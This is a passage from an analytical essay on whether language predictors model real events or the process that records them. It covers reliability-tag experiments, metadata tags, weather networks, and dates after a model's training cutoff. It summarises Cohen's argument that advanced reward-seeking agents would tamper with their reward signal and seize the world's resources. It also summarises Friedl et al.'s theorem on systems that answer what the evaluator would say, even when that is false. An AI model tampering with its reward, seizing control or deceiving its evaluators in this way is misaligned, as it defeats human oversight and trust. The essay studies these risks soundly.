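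Each definition started with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. Using the reliable definitions therefore lowered the loss on the questions, and using the others raised it. The gauge argument applies here, with one gauge that works and one that is always wrong.

In a second stage of training, the same model received only definitions, for new people and aliases. These definitions were all correct, but some had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new random strings. The second stage contained no questions, so relying on one tag more than the other could not have lowered the loss there. The model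 had also learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then varied how often the tags were right. The model treated the two tags alike when they gave no information about accuracy, and treated them more differently as they became more informative. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions.

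The effect only became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and it mostly disappeared when the person's name came before the alias. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a brand-new third tag worked better than definitions with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. They also acknowledge that their data are artificial and that they cannot conclusively explain the mechanism.

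A full camera model would represent who claimed what and then decide how far to believe each claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this by asking the network about an alias and trying to identify, from its internal activity as it answered, which tag had introduced that alias. They could not do so in the standard format. The network seems to have absorbed one source's claims more deeply than the other's without keeping a usable record of where each claim came from. This conclusion depends on the format, because they could identify the tag when they put the alias before it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers an interpretation closer to a camera model, in which the network infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of the data it has seen.

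*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) provides a cleaner test, using small transformers and a task with a known best answer. The networks had to predict numbers that followed a hidden rule. Half of the training prompts included a description of the rule, which was correct 100%, 99% or 90% of the time, depending on the network. The ideal predictor weights the description by its reliability, and the networks came close to this. In the worst case, the description was worth as much to the network as 14.3 examples of the rule, against 16.1 for the ideal predictor. The prompts didn't state how reliable the description was, so the networks must have learned the fault rate from the training data.

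When the researchers changed the reliability of the descriptions after training, the networks in the experiment kept using the old rate. A description alone doesn't show that its source has become less reliable, just as a "normal" reading doesn't show that the gauge has started to jam more often.

The evidence from realistic documents is weaker. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines a method for implanting a false fact in a language model by training it further on synthetic documents that support the fact. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in those documents had little effect on how much the model learned. It mattered more whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with the rest of the invented story. This does not necessarily contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because in their experiment relying on the wrong source led to worse predictions of other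 items in the file. If every document in a file supports the same claim, discounting the less credible ones does not improve predictions in this way.

Finished language models seem to have some sense of which sources are credible. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text have built-in expectations about the credibility of news outlets, though it covers only eight outlets and measures credibility against ratings it describes as contested. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews less encouraging results. In a large test, models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and they relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. In another test, models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when the less credible source repeated its claim several times.

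Log loss could produce this pattern. Other sites copy claims from popular sources, so popularity helps predict which sentences will appear again in the file. Claims that people keep repeating are also likely to be recorded, whether or not they are true. A predictor could therefore model the spread of claims well and still be poor at judging sources. The review doesn't establish this as the cause, however, and training after pretraining may also have shaped the models' answers.

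### Labels that name the source

Most training text has no label identifying its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. They also rarely see several documents on the same subject together, which would make errors in any one of them easier to notice. In the river example, the file contains both the gauge reading and the flood story, but thousands of unrelated pages separate them.

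Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, supplied the missing label by putting each document's website domain name before its text during the first 90% of training. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model could also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

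The labels still helped when Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, which again gave 56.7%. The model therefore doesn't need to recognise the name of a trustworthy website, as long as the label shows which documents belong together. Short topic labels written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%, so the groups don't have to be sources. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour documents from useful groups, but they also consider that it may only organise the material better, without learning how good any group is.

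The link to log loss is also indirect, because the labels improved the test scores without improving the forecasts of the records. Perplexity, which rises and falls with average log loss, was 13.3 on held-out text for the model with labels and 13.2 for the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and a one-point gain in test scores is small, although they found similar gains with other model sizes and collections of text.

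*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a larger gain. A model given full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, and its perplexity was lower from the start of training. The address therefore helps predict the text that follows it, as one would expect if text differs in consistent ways between websites. Unlike Gao and colleagues, the study found no noticeable benefit from topic labels, possibly because its topic and format labels were broader categories. Labels for document quality made no noticeable difference either.

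Training with source labels can make a model perform worse when the labels are missing. When Gao and colleagues kept the labels throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average score dropped to 50.3%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with a hidden structure designed by the researchers, and found that labels impair a model's ability to infer hidden properties of a text from a short passage. This is consistent with training on log loss, because if a label always identifies the source, inferring the source from the text no longer lowers the loss. Training without labels therefore pushes a predictor more strongly to model that part of the recording process.

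### Forecasting the atmosphere or the instruments

In weather forecasting, developers can choose whether a network learns from recorded observations or from an estimate of the weather itself. Many systems learn from a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a physical model of the atmosphere to reconstruct past weather, giving values such as temperature and wind at every point of a regular grid. GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the next state of the grid from earlier states, using the reanalysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

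Some weather-forecasting networks are trained on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model. When meteorologists build a reanalysis, they reject suspicious readings and give less weight to instruments with larger errors, so the network doesn't have to learn how thermometers fail. But the network is still trained to match a record of the weather, including the record's remaining errors. If the reanalysis is consistently too warm over an ocean with few instruments, training pushes the network to be too warm there as well.

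GraphDOP, a system from ECMWF, learns directly from observations, including weather station readings and satellite measurements of radiation. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes how GraphDOP combines these observations into an internal representation of the atmosphere's state and then predicts later observations. Several other systems also work from observations, including OMG-HD, which *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites.

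A network trained on satellite data needs some model of the instruments, because a satellite that views the same air at a slant gets a different reading. The slanted path takes the radiation through more of the atmosphere. A network that ignored the angle would have a higher training loss, much as the event model does because of the jams. GraphDOP receives the viewing angle as an input, along with the time, the place and the height of the sun, but it has to learn how they affect the reading.

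To produce a map, users give GraphDOP the coordinates of each point on a grid, and it predicts what an instrument there would read, even where there is none. The map looks like a GraphCast forecast, but its numbers mean something different. If the weather stations around a city stand next to warm asphalt, GraphDOP's map should tend to show the temperature beside the asphalt. A network trained on a reanalysis, such as GraphCast, should instead show whatever temperature the reanalysis estimated from those readings.

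It is harder to say which approach gives better forecasts. The 2025 study of GraphDOP cannot settle this, because its purpose was to examine the network's internal representation, not to achieve the best possible skill. Its researchers trained the network on only a selection of instruments, with data from 2013 to the start of 2022. Any comparison also favours networks trained to predict whatever the forecasts are scored against, whether a reanalysis or station readings. A fairer test would use readings from instruments that neither network had trained on and that had not contributed to the reanalysis.

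## What training cannot settle when the records are always right

Suppose the river gauge never jammed in the ten years the training file covers. The winters were mild and no debris came near it, so every reading matched the river. An event model and a camera model can then make the same forecast for every day in the file. The camera model might have a variable for ice and give a "normal" reading a probability of 0.9 on icy storm days, because ice holds the gauge's float in place. The file has no such day, so both models give "high" 0.999 on every storm day in it, and their losses are equal. Their forecasts first differ on an icy storm day, when the event model still gives "high" 0.999 and the camera model gives it 0.1.

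More data of the same kind can't separate them. One standard way to compare explanations gives each a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its description in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. After a file $D$, the odds of the camera model $C$ against the event model $E$ are

$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(E\mid D)} = 2^{L(E)-L(C)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid E)}$$

When the two models forecast every record equally well, the last fraction is 1, no matter how long the file is. If the ice adds 10 bits to the camera model's description, the odds against that model are 1,024 to 1 after one year of readings and the same after a thousand. A single "normal" reading on an icy storm day cuts the odds to about 1.1 to 1, because the camera model gave that reading 900 times the probability. Networks don't calculate these odds, but the formula shows that when the file has no errors,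 the choice between the models depends on whatever preference is built into the training method.

### A message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe the same ambiguity in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent chooses actions, receives observations and a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring more reward. They analysed an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from these signals, and concluded that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may infer that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

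In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is never wrong. A camera points at it, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, it is the number in the camera's image.

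Someone could tell the models apart by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The agent would receive the number on the paper as its reward, so the distal model's prediction would be wrong. A later experiment might show that the reward is the signal in a wire behind the camera, but no experiment could show that it is the number on the box, because a change to the box that doesn't reach the camera doesn't change the reward.

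For a predictor, the event model is distal and the camera model is proximal. If the gauge reads "normal" while every other record shows a flood, that is evidence against the event model. If the gauge works perfectly under ice, the camera model was wrong about ice, but the gauge could still have some other fault. No reading can refute the claim that the file contains whatever the gauge sent.

### The premises of the argument

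Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and it takes into account what it could gain by learning more.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the distal model.
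4. Experiments that separate the two models are possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

An agent that forms good hypotheses, plans well, keeps an open mind and can experiment with little loss will test the two models and drop the distal one. Cohen concludes from the remaining assumptions, about power and skill, that the agent would do best by taking control of the world's resources, so that nobody could ever stop it from getting a high number.

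In the essay, Cohen estimates how often each assumption might fail. The estimates are personal judgements, which he deliberately made more favourable to human survival than he thinks likely.

Critics of the assumption about hypotheses object that an agent can earn reward without aiming at it. They point out that people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. Cohen answers that people have many inborn drives and are not pure reinforcement learners. He also asks critics to imagine an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to guess on its first tries what brings reward, check its guesses and then use what it has learned. This argument is persuasive for tasks in which the agent has to find out what counts as success. Cohen's further claim is weaker. He argues that an agent with this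 skill would also use it on tasks that don't require it, though he concedes that some narrow tasks need no such reasoning. He gives a 10% chance that the assumption fails for even 5% of very advanced agents.

The planning assumption is less secure. Cohen himself has designed a pessimistic agent that violates it. He notes that developers already build systems that stay close to imitating people, and these systems might also violate the assumption by accident. He gives a 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents.

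How easily an agent can test where its reward comes from depends on its situation. A chess program that can only choose among legal moves has almost no way to test whether its reward comes from winning or from a computer's record of the win. An agent that cares only about the near future has less time to benefit from an experiment, and an agent that has stopped learning gains nothing from one. To limit the agent's power, Cohen suggests sealing it off together with its human operator for the length of a task. A theoretical argument might then show that the agent can't reach its own reward signal. The assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent would win is close to a definition, since Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" for an agent that could take over the world if it wanted to.

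### What carries over to predictors

Writing in The Decoder, the researchers limit their claim to reinforcement learning agents that can intervene in their own feedback. A predictor that learns from a fixed file cannot intervene in this way. It performs no experiments and seeks no reward, so the assumptions about planning, experiments, power and winning don't apply to it, and the argument gives it no motive to cover the lens.

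The part about evidence does apply to predictors, even more clearly than to agents. An agent might be uncertain whether its reward stands for something else, but a predictor's log loss depends only on its forecasts and the records.

Cohen's assumption about bias only requires the agent to take the proximal model seriously, because an experiment then decides between it and the distal model. A predictor cannot run an experiment, so its built-in preference alone determines what it forecasts for the first icy storm. A modest preference for the distal model would at most delay the outcome for an agent, but in a predictor it might produce an event model that lasts until the gauge fails.

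### Which model is simpler

The usual guess is that this preference arises because training favours simple solutions, which could help the event model. Cohen considers an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. He thinks "the world is a chessboard, and reward comes from winning" is far simpler for that agent than a model with the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records who won, and he expects the agent to treat the simpler model as settled. A predictor trained only on the weather and river levels of one valley is in a similar position. To describe a jam, it would have to describe ice, floats and metal arms, none of which appear in its file, and if the file contains no jams, that description would not improve its predictions on that file.

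Computation also favours the event model, because working out what a gauge would send takes extra steps, and on every day in the file the result equals the height of the river. A network that goes straight from the river to the reading can use the saved computation on records that it still predicts badly. Training also changes a network's weights only where the change would lower the loss on examples in the file, so the loss does not favour developing or keeping weights that matter only when there is ice on the gauge. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and would slowly erase a mechanism that nothing else uses.

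Even a vague suspicion about the gauge adds to the loss. Suppose a camera model doesn't represent ice and starts out treating every possible jam rate as equally likely. After $N$ storm days without a jam, it assigns a probability of $1/(N+2)$ to a jam on the next one. The total extra loss over those $N$ days is $\ln(N+1)$, which is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits, after 1,000 storm days. It grows very slowly after that, doubling only after a million storm days.

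The argument for the camera model assumes a richer file, one that also contains accurate physics textbooks, plumbing manuals and photographs of frozen rivers. To predict them well, a network needs an account of how ice grips floating objects. The gauge is a float on an arm, so the same account implies that it will stick. The camera model then needs almost nothing extra for its ice rule, while the event model needs an exception that exempts this gauge from the behaviour of every other float. Cohen makes a similar point about agents. Once an agent has to understand cameras and computers for its work, the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees adds little complexity. He also expects developers to build advanced agents on top of pretrained models of the world, which would already have this understanding.

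With text, truth is harder to specify than the contents of the file. To forecast the stories of a newspaper that has never printed a mistake, a predictor needs to model how its reporters work, because that determines which facts they mention and in what words. In a camera model, the reporters write what they believe. An event model also needs the rule that what they believe is always true. Unlike the height of a river, truth is not a single variable that the rule can refer to, because a claim about a school roof and a claim about an election depend on different parts of the world. "What is true" may therefore take a longer instruction to specify than "what the reporters write", and the longer instruction doesn't improve any forecasts when the file has no mistakes.

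These arguments depend on facts that nobody knows. Description length varies with the language used. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the difference in length has a fixed upper limit, but that limit can easily exceed the few bits that separate two models of a gauge. It also isn't clear that trained networks follow description length closely. Krestnikov's experiments failed to confirm that compression explains a network's preference for correct answers. A single network might also treat gauges as faultless and newspapers as fallible.

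Cohen offers a different reason to doubt a strong bias against the proximal model. An agent that rejects, without evidence, hypotheses that a person would find reasonable is dogmatic, and dogmatism should make it less competent in general. He still gives a 25% chance that at least 35% of very advanced agents have such a bias. The argument from dogmatism is weaker for a predictor whose records are always right. Its training never includes a case in which the event model's confidence in the gauge is mistaken, so log loss doesn't penalise that confidence.

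Developers could try to make the agent favor the distal model. One of Cohen's interviewers suggests putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model can accommodate this. If the developers press a button to cancel a reward, the proximal model becomes "the number the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button", which is slightly longer than before, while the distal model stays the same. He thinks many such moves might make the proximal model too long for the agent to consider, and would like people to investigate whether this is practical.

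### A weather reporter in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues study a related problem for systems that answer questions. In their main example, an AI system receives a question about the weather and a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram. Circles stand for chance variables, such as the measurements. A square stands for the system's decision, here its answer, and a diamond for the score the system is trained to raise. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means the system has that variable's value when it answers.

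In the diagram, a variable is observable for a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. Nobody measures the sunshine in the example, and it has no arrow into the system's answer, but it influences the temperature and rainfall readings, so the system can make a guess about it. The developers see the same reports, so the sunshine is latent for them too, and their score can't depend on it directly. Two parties with the same data can still differ in how well they guess. In another example, a drone and its operator both receive LiDAR data, which are distances measured with laser light. The operator can't interpret them, but the drone's software may infer from them the shapes of the objects around it.

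The diagram also represents changes in conditions, called distributional shifts. Suppose the temperatures in training average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C. Switching to reports from a hotter country changes the average to 20°C and the standard deviation to 4°C, but leaves the other causal links unchanged. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy, or way of answering, for every possible shift. An agent is robustly capable if its policy for each shift gets the highest possible expected score under that shift.

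Suppose the anemometer, which measures wind, jams and always shows "no wind", and the system learns of the fault. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system is scored against observations from a different station. A robustly capable system then stops repeating the report and answers from the usual frequency of wind, or from what the temperature and rainfall suggest. If the system were scored against its own weather report, the best answer would still be "no wind". The two scoring methods give the same marks as long as the two stations agree, as they would if the anemometer had never jammed.

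### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the system's own model of the world makes most likely. Let $P_A$ be the probabilities in that model, $x$ what the system observes and $Y$ the variable in question. An answer $y$ is then honest if no value $v$ has a higher probability:

$$P_A(Y=y\mid x) = \max_{v} P_A(Y=v\mid x)$$

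Friedl and colleagues represent beliefs as a causal model and take no position on whether AI systems have minds. Their definition covers a single best guess, so a system doesn't have to state how confident it is.

A football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate will occasionally repeat one of their mistakes. Those calls are honest but false, and no one in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks someone has bribed them, so he disallows a good goal. His call is also honest, but it is false because his model of the situation is bad.

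Honest answers can be false in only these two ways, and Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide once both are ruled out. The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that, in almost all suitable environments, an agent's world model approaches the true one as the agent becomes more capable. If the agent's observations are enough to identify the right answer, the true model gives that answer a probability of 1. A close enough copy gives it a probability above one half, so it is the agent's best guess. Rewarding correct answers therefore rewards honest ones, provided that somebody can tell which answers are correct.

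### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues then add the evaluator, the person or mechanism that marks the answers. In their example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an AI system learns to predict the right label. Every training label is accurate. Later the system receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A system that fits the training data could answer "faulty" because that is true, or "correct" because the engineer would have said so. They call a system that does the latter an evaluation simulator.

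If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. Similarly, faulty records push a predictor towards a camera model. The impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator is always right in training but errs under some condition that training didn't include. In that case, a training strategy that is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

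1. Define two scoring rules. Under $U$, an answer scores 1 if it is the most likely true value given what the system observes. Under $\tilde U$, it scores 1 if it matches the evaluator's verdict.
2. In training, the most likely verdict is always the most likely truth, so the same answers are best under both rules. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity.
3. Under some condition outside training, the evaluator errs. An answer that scores 1 under $U$ there scores 0 under $\tilde U$, and vice versa.
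4. Consider a system that has an accurate model of the world and gives the best answers under $\tilde U$ in all conditions. Its answers in training are also the best under $U$, so a strategy that is indifferent between capable systems may produce it.
5. When the evaluator errs, this system gives the mistaken verdict, although its own model makes a different answer more likely.

The system in step 5 is as competent as the honest one and has the same model of the world. Its failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

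Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and system share one set of variables, that every question names exactly one of them, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. They also assume that the evaluator guesses using a correct model of the world, which they call overly optimistic. Most of these assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, which strengthens a negative result. Without shared variables, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be, since a system with no variable for sunshine has no best guess about it. Some of the supporting results, including the one about predictable mistakes, also require that answers affect nothing except the score, but the proof of the impossibility theorem doesn't.

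According to Friedl and colleagues, the results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the one Bengio and colleagues propose. To apply them to a predictor of records, we can treat the forecast as the answer, the event as the latent variable and the file as the evaluator. One difference is that log loss scores a whole probability distribution, while the theorem is about a single best guess. A predictor that forecasts "normal" for an icy storm also isn't dishonest, because its forecast is a correct answer to a question about the gauge, not the river.

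### What the qualifiers leave open

In short, the theorem is that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. It gives no probability of failure, so it applies equally to a strategy that produces an evaluation simulator in half of all training runs and to one that does so in one run in a million. Watching the system under the training conditions wouldn't let developers confirm that a strategy almost always works, because honest systems and simulators give the same answers there.

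They could test it in cases where they have better information than the usual evaluator. For example, they could let ice form around a spare gauge, measure the river by hand, and check whether the system's answers about the river match the gauge or the hand measurement. Training on such cases would remove the ambiguity about ice. The hand measurement would then be part of the evaluator, and the theorem would apply again if that measurement could fail under some other condition. Each round narrows the set of conditions in which a simulator could go wrong, and for a river gauge that might be enough. Narrowing the set is much harder for questions that no person can check by any method.

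The words "depends only on agent behaviour" exclude strategies that also use a system's internal activity. Two systems that give the same answers can compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the network's internals.

The same wording also obscures a difference between the summary and the formal theorem, which is about strategies that are indifferent between capable systems. A strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. For example, training that scored only answers could still reliably produce honest systems, and never simulators, because honest systems were simpler. Friedl and colleagues count a strategy as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A training method can therefore fall under the theorem simply because nobody has established which kind of system it favours. A proof that a method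 favours honest systems would take it outside the theorem, but the simplicity arguments are far from supplying one.

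## How a learned recording process is extended to new cases

Even if the file contains enough errors for training to produce a camera model, it shows the camera at work only on certain websites and only up to a certain date. If the last page dates from December 2024, all rules that agree about the pages up to then have the same loss, even if they disagree about later pages. The forecasts for new cases therefore depend on how the predictor extends its camera model, just as the forecast for the first icy storm depended on a preference that no reading had tested.

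### Where the camera stops

A model's training data might include pages from a local newspaper's website, dated 2010 to 2024. Under a narrow rule, the recording process is "pages that this collection gathered by December 2024". Under a wider rule, it is "pages on this website, whenever somebody gathers them", which includes articles from 2030. It could also be "any text that the developers train this model on", including text they gather later for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular use.

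Now a user gives the predictor the opening of a flood report dated March 2030. Under the narrow rule, a real article from 2030 cannot be among the records, so the text must be fiction, a misprint or a forecast written before 2025. Under either of the wider rules, it may be a real report, and the predictor has to estimate how the valley will have changed by 2030.

Invented numbers show how much depends on the rule. Suppose one page in 100,000 has a false future date, because it is fiction or contains a misprint. Suppose also that the predictor assigns a 1% probability to a new page coming from a later collection, in which one page in 20 dates from 2030. A genuine 2030 page then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, and is 50 times as likely as a false date. If the probability of a later collection is one in a million instead, a false date is 200 times as likely as a genuine 2030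 page. The pages in the file can't be used to check this probability, because they all come from the earlier collection.

Hubinger and colleagues see reasons for both outcomes. Training text comes from many years, so the model should not treat an extension to later years as implausible. Developers also sometimes pretrain a model on text up to 2021 and then fine-tune it on text from 2022, and later pages would be ordinary to a model whose camera includes fine-tuning data. But no model has ever been trained on a page from its own future, and a page written today can fit almost any prompt about 2030.

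Even the last training date is often unclear. For the language model Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's stated cutoff was January 2025, but the model's own answer was April 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing models' knowledge, found two partial cutoffs, in February 2023 and December 2024, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the main stage of training on a large body of text. Preference data that developers collect from users afterwards can leak a little information about later events. For models trained on such data, a description of the recording process is more accurate if it includes fine-tuning data.

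If the recording process a predictor has learned stops in the present, users can only obtain documents that somebody could plausibly write now. A prompt that presents a great scientific advance as today's news would then need a strange explanation, such as deception by a machine inside the predicted world. A predictor that also covers future documents avoids this limit, but it may forecast the output of dangerous AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues do not say which kind of predictor is preferable.

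### How models treat future dates

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues reported informal tests in which they asked text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democrats' success in the midterm elections even when the report was dated to an odd-numbered year, which has no midterms, and a report of snow in New York dated July.

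Researchers who prompted GPT-3.5 for text from a future date found that it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. They tentatively concluded that it treated text about the future as fiction. They removed an earlier demonstration in which a future date seemed to improve the model's answer, because further tests left it unclear whether the effect was real. The models tested are now obsolete, and all had received further training after pretraining.

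van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used a more systematic test. They had models continue the phrase "In [year] there". The verb "was" places the year in the past, while "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely than the alternatives as the model's implicit present. Across 13 models with pretraining only, that year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data.

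This result fits a predictor that has inferred when its data collection ended, but a predictor that only matches how often each tense follows each year could produce it too. The OLMo 2 models trained on two collections of text, one after the other. Counts of the same phrase in samples of the text gave an implicit present of 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. The smallest model's implicit present moved from 2021 to 2023, so it may only have matched those frequencies.

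The researchers then tried to change which year a fine-tuned version of the small model treated as the present. They told it that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the year, it gave the stated one in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses switched at that year in only 1.7%. Among larger and more recent models, the best result for verb tenses was 53.3%, and the others were all below 40%.

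Fine-tuning on text with altered years had more effect. When van Adrichem and colleagues moved all the years forward so that the present became 2041, the model's verb tenses switched at 2040. They switched at 2050 with a present of 2058, but at 2022 with a present of 2223 and at 2020 with a present of 1988. Later dates in fine-tuning data can therefore move a model's implicit present, but only within a limited range. The experiment tested only verb tense, so it does not show whether a model with a present of 2041 would forecast the events of that year.

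More capable models have also had trouble with text from after their training data. In November 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the model kept answering that the year was 2024, even after he gave it news articles and search screenshots, and replied that he was trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date once it had access to the web.

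*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, collects excerpts from the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro displays before it answers. In them, the model describes genuine news from 2026 as satire, a simulated scenario or a test. A model that had learned a recording process that stops at the training cutoff would be left with explanations like these for a later page. But the excerpts are one user's examples, and the final answers were nearly always reasonable. Fine-tuning may also be responsible. One commenter wondered whether training against prompt injection, in which deceptive text is used to take control of a model, had made the model suspicious of surprising claims.

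In *RealFactBench* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o at checking claims fell from 70.07% for items from before 2024 to 48.74% for items from after 2025. Such a drop does not by itself show that a model rejects recent events as fake, because a model that lacked the relevant facts would also do worse.

### Tags for date and address

Hubinger and colleagues suggest two ways to make a predictor extend its camera into the future. One is to train it on text in order of date, so that it has seen only earlier text when it predicts later text. The predictor in the vault learns from footage in sequence in the same way. If the gaps between the earlier and later text are long, the training data contains few examples, and if they are short, the model may not learn to forecast years ahead.

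The other way is to tag every document with its date and web address. A user who wants the newspaper's coverage of 2030 would write the paper's address and a 2030 date in the tag. A novel from 2015 that is set in 2030 would have a 2015 tag, and a parody on another site would have that site's address. The tag therefore distinguishes real 2030 reports from present-day texts that claim to be from 2030, which may not be possible from the text alone. This method still gives no guarantee, because a model with a strict time limit on its training data has not been trained on any tag dated after that limit.

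Date tags have some experimental support. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that putting the date before each training text improved a model's memory for facts that hold only at certain times and made its confidence about future changes more accurate. But two tags may not work better than one. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), the web address and a detailed quality score each helped when placed alone before documents, but using both gave about the same final performance as using no tags.

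Hubinger and colleagues would insert the tags at random points in the text, each after a special marker, with the date and address in random order. A user could then put the marker after any passage to see which dates and websites the model predicts as likely. Gao and colleagues' method does not allow this because it leaves the address out of the loss, so the model learns to use an address but not to predict one. They left it out because scoring it had slightly reduced later performance.

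A tag is also a record, so it can be wrong. The newspaper archive that dated a 2009 flood to 2019 would put a false tag on every old article. A tag can also be too early, as when an editor adds later news to a page that keeps its original date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that must avoid such pages, so its developers instruct the search filter not to rely on the publication date alone. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) points to printed works that were misdated during digitisation. If a file contains many texts dated too early, a model learns that an early date is compatible with later knowledge, and conditioning on the date constrains its predictions less.

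More accurate tags let a user set stranger conditions before the predictor switches to the explanation that the tag is wrong. In another invented example, a user's prompt has the newspaper's address, a date in 2030 and a report that the river has dried up. Suppose the predictor gives a real report of this kind a probability of 1 in 10,000. The alternative is a hoax with a false tag. If one tag in 100 is false and one page in 1,000 with a false tag is such a hoax, the hoax has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the real report is ten times as likely. If only one tag in 10,000 is false, the real report is 1,000 times as likely.

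For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit in advance to making every tag in training as genuine as they can, and to make this obvious to the model, so that it never explains a future date as a deliberate false label. They think users can still put false tags in prompts, which is unavoidable if someone in 2026 asks for an article from 2030. This works only if the recording process the model has learned covers the training data and not the prompts. If developers later train on saved conversations, the users' false tags become part of the training data.

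Many chat models already receive a date of this kind, because the software that prepares the user's message adds the current date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only this date and repeated tests whose answers did not depend on it. Between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The date clearly acts as a condition, but much of its effect may have little to do with time, since moving it by one day changed 4.3% of answers and changing the number of questions processed together changed 4.2%.

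### Predicting the filter or the prompt

Developers might try to make a condition more plausible to a predictor, such as the valley having had no flood in 2009, by deleting every page that mentions the flood from the training file. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to predict the filter. The file would lack flood stories whether there was no flood or the collectors had removed the reports.

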